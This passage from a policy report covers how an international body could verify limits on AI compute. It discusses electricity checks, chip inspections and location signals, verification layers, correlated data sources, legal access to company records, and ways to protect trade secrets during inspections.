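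Inspectors can use electricity records as a rough check on a site they already know about. According to Epoch AI, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the rest of the servers and the cooling also use power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a site that declares 40,000 of them should draw about 56 megawatts. If it draws 100 megawatts, the declaration is incomplete. But if 1,500 of the 40,000 chips are missing from the site, as in the earlier example, power use falls by only about 2 megawatts, which is less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

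### Counting and locating chips on site

Physical inspection is the most dependable check available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as deployable today, but points out that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The same paper cites a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits. The highest level adds short-notice visits, tests of hardware samples and monitoring designed to detect deception. The scale's creators consider this level not yet feasible.

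Between visits, inspectors could send a chip owner a list of randomly chosen serial numbers. Under the scheme Avellar and Grunewald describe, the owner must deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. They expect little disruption, since operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one group of 1,056 chips at an American research centre. An international body would need its own offices for this, with secure storage and staff who can recognise a genuine chip. Nobody has tried the scheme with AI chips.

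Location signals would need even less access. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which answers with a digital signature that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km. This can confirm the chip's region but not its building, and it works only for installed and connected chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year, which is similar to the cost of 5 to 30 extra inspections by the invented body.

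Scher and Thiergart expected location checks on AI chips to take two to four years to develop, but in 2026 Avellar and Grunewald included them among measures that could be in place in about a year. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

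However, the two estimates concern different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive for companies, while Scher and Thiergart want a method that works against the most capable governments, so a system that is ready for export control may still be too weak for a treaty.

### Six ways to learn what the chips compute

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of declared and undeclared uses of compute into four questions: whether the declared computations happened as described, whether they followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared data centres. A violator will choose the kind of violation that the body is least likely to catch. If the body would catch the four kinds with probabilities of 90, 80, 60 and 30 per cent, its overall chance of catching a violator is close to 30 per cent, and raising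 the 90 to 95 would barely improve it.

Each of their six layers is a separate set of methods that could answer all four questions if fully developed. The table pairs each layer with the closest estimate by Scher and Thiergart.

| Layer | How it would work | Feasibility and time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Medium, 1–4 years |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Medium, 2–5 years |
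| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signs, and a trusted computer re-runs samples of the work | High, 1–3 years for the sensors alone |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | High, under 1 year |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare the answers | High, under 1 year |
| National intelligence | Governments use agents, intercepted signals and financial records | High, under 1 year for most methods |

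"High" means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. A finance ministry can therefore treat "1–3 years" as the least time the work could take.

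Nobody knows how well the three layers that rely on people would work. A whistleblower programme might reveal a hidden data centre in its first month or receive no reports for ten years, so a lack of reports from staff is weak evidence that a declaration is true.

A simpler method needs no access to a company's code. Inspectors could divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128 that exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions in text, but not as an efficient part of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment, inspections and cameras would be enough to enforce this. The method would also restrict some lawful work, such as services that generate video.

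Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a somewhat more optimistic timeline, concluding that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install purpose-built monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had verified. The report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

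The superintelligence agreement would combine several of these methods at every declared site, including cameras, power and heat measurements, re-run computations and on-site inspectors. It would also make the international body responsible for developing better methods, so research would become a permanent part of the body's budget.

### When two records have one source

Several sources improve an estimate only if they go wrong for different reasons. If n sources each have a standard error σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the standard error of their average is

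σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The table applies this to the state that declared 970,000 chips, expressing the 30,000-chip gap in standard errors and assuming the sources still average 1,000,000.

| Number of sources | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

With four unrelated sources, the gap is as convincing as the 60,000-chip gap was with one. But a hundred sources with a correlation of 0.5 provide no more evidence than two unrelated ones.

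Published figures on AI chips can depend on one another. Epoch AI bases its estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips on its own estimate of how many Nvidia has sold, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data. Agreement among the three counts is weak evidence that they are right, because a mistake in the sales estimate would affect them all. Misunderstanding a single term could cause such a mistake. To divide up Nvidia's revenue, for example, Epoch AI had to work out whether "hyperscalers" and "large cloud providers" meant the same companies.

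Deliberate deception can have the same effect. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the men misled inspectors about the equipment at a site. They had allegedly supplied both the machines and the labels, so checking a machine and checking its serial number would not have been independent tests.

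If one ministry compiled a state's chip register, import statistics and electricity figures, it could make them agree, and the state would pass every test. The body should therefore ask who first recorded each number. A utility's bills and a chip maker's shipping records are a good pair because the two companies have different customers and measure different things. A cloud company's bills and a developer's register also come from separate firms, but both firms may want to hide a violation, which is a reason to add a source outside the industry.

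### Evidence from inside AI companies

Outsiders are beginning to get more access to AI companies, though none of the new arrangements serves an international body. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch training runs in progress and read the original records instead of a summary.

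These are promises by two American companies, which can choose the evaluators and may be able to end the arrangement. The Gujarat experiment showed that auditors report more truthfully when the company they check doesn't choose and pay them. Evaluators would also know only what happened at the company they evaluate, so they could not say whether a Chinese developer had kept to the same limit.

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. A legal duty is harder to drop than a promise, although a legislature can repeal it. How useful the audits are to an international body will depend on what the auditors examine. A thorough audit of whether a company followed its own safety plan might not cover how many chips it used.

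The European Commission has had the most direct power since August 2026, when it became able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers to document, among other things, how much computing they used to train a model and how long the training took, which are the figures needed for an agreement limiting training runs. If a provider refuses or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers models offered in the EU and excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not cover a secret government model.

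### What an international body could lawfully receive

An international body could immediately use public material, including company accounts, satellite images, published audit reports and the documents that developers release with their models. Krawec considers a database of such material one of the most feasible steps, since nobody has to give permission. The IAEA's equivalent database collects new items twice a day, and its analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining it.

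An embedded evaluator could pass on confidential material if the contract with the company allows it, but the company can't waive the secrecy of classified government work or of its customers' data. American export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Some international inspectors might therefore need a licence to see material that an American evaluator can see without one.

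Illinois could publish audit reports, but it probably could not agree on its own to supply confidential ones, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress to consent to their agreements with foreign powers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with other countries' regulators if it has an agreement with them that protects the information. An international verification body is not a country's regulator, so the EU would probably have to change the law or make a separate agreement before the Commission could send the body a company's answers.

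Members could avoid most of these difficulties by creating a new reporting duty instead of reusing data collected for another purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to pass national laws that make companies report what the OPCW needs. An AI agreement could likewise require each member to make its companies file training records for the body. BIS could share its export filings under a similar law. Such laws would permit the body to receive the data, but a member that turned hostile could still repeal its law or stop enforcing it.

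### Protecting secrets during checks

The main objection to all this access is that inspectors could learn, and leak, secrets worth billions of euros. This applies much more to checks on what the chips computed than to a chip balance, satellite images or most site counts, which expose little that a rival could use. Baker and colleagues regard a list of data centres as far less sensitive than the models and code inside them, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

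Confidentiality rules are the oldest way to protect the information that a verification body receives. The OPCW classifies this information, limits who may read it and can discipline staff who disclose it. But the Chemical Weapons Convention says that the organisation is not liable if its staff break confidentiality. If an AI body had the same rule, a company whose most valuable model leaked could not recover its loss from the body, and a body with a budget of €120 million couldn't pay such a claim anyway. The threat of discipline can deter carelessness, but it is much less likely to stop an inspector who works for an intelligence service.

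Managed access limits what inspectors see. Under the same convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens and let inspectors enter only some rooms, which they choose at random, but it must then try to show in another way that it is complying. The United States went further and forbade the OPCW to take samples out of the country for analysis. Managed access should work well for counting chips, because inspectors can read serial numbers with the screens off. It is much less useful for checking a training run, because the code and model that inspectors would need to examine are also what must be kept secret.

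Devices that both sides trust are meant to let inspectors check a declaration without seeing the code and data behind it. The inspected state would put its code and data into a sealed system, the inspectors would supply a test, and the system would release only a short answer such as "complies" or "does not comply". Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with a version of this feature, called confidential computing. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to test a model without exposing it. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a capable state, and a government might not trust a chip designed by its rival's industry.

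Nuclear arms control offers a discouraging precedent. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon part inside. The engineers showed that the approach could work, but the governments never used it. Verification would be harder for AI, because a device would have to assess a computation instead of measuring a metal, and the chips it monitored would change every few years.

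Until such devices exist, governments can choose rules that inspectors can check without seeing code, such as limits on the number of chips at a site or on the speed of connections between them. These limits are cruder than a rule about what a model can do, and they will sometimes restrict harmless work. But the body could start checking them with cameras, meters and inspectors, and a company would have much less to fear from a leak.
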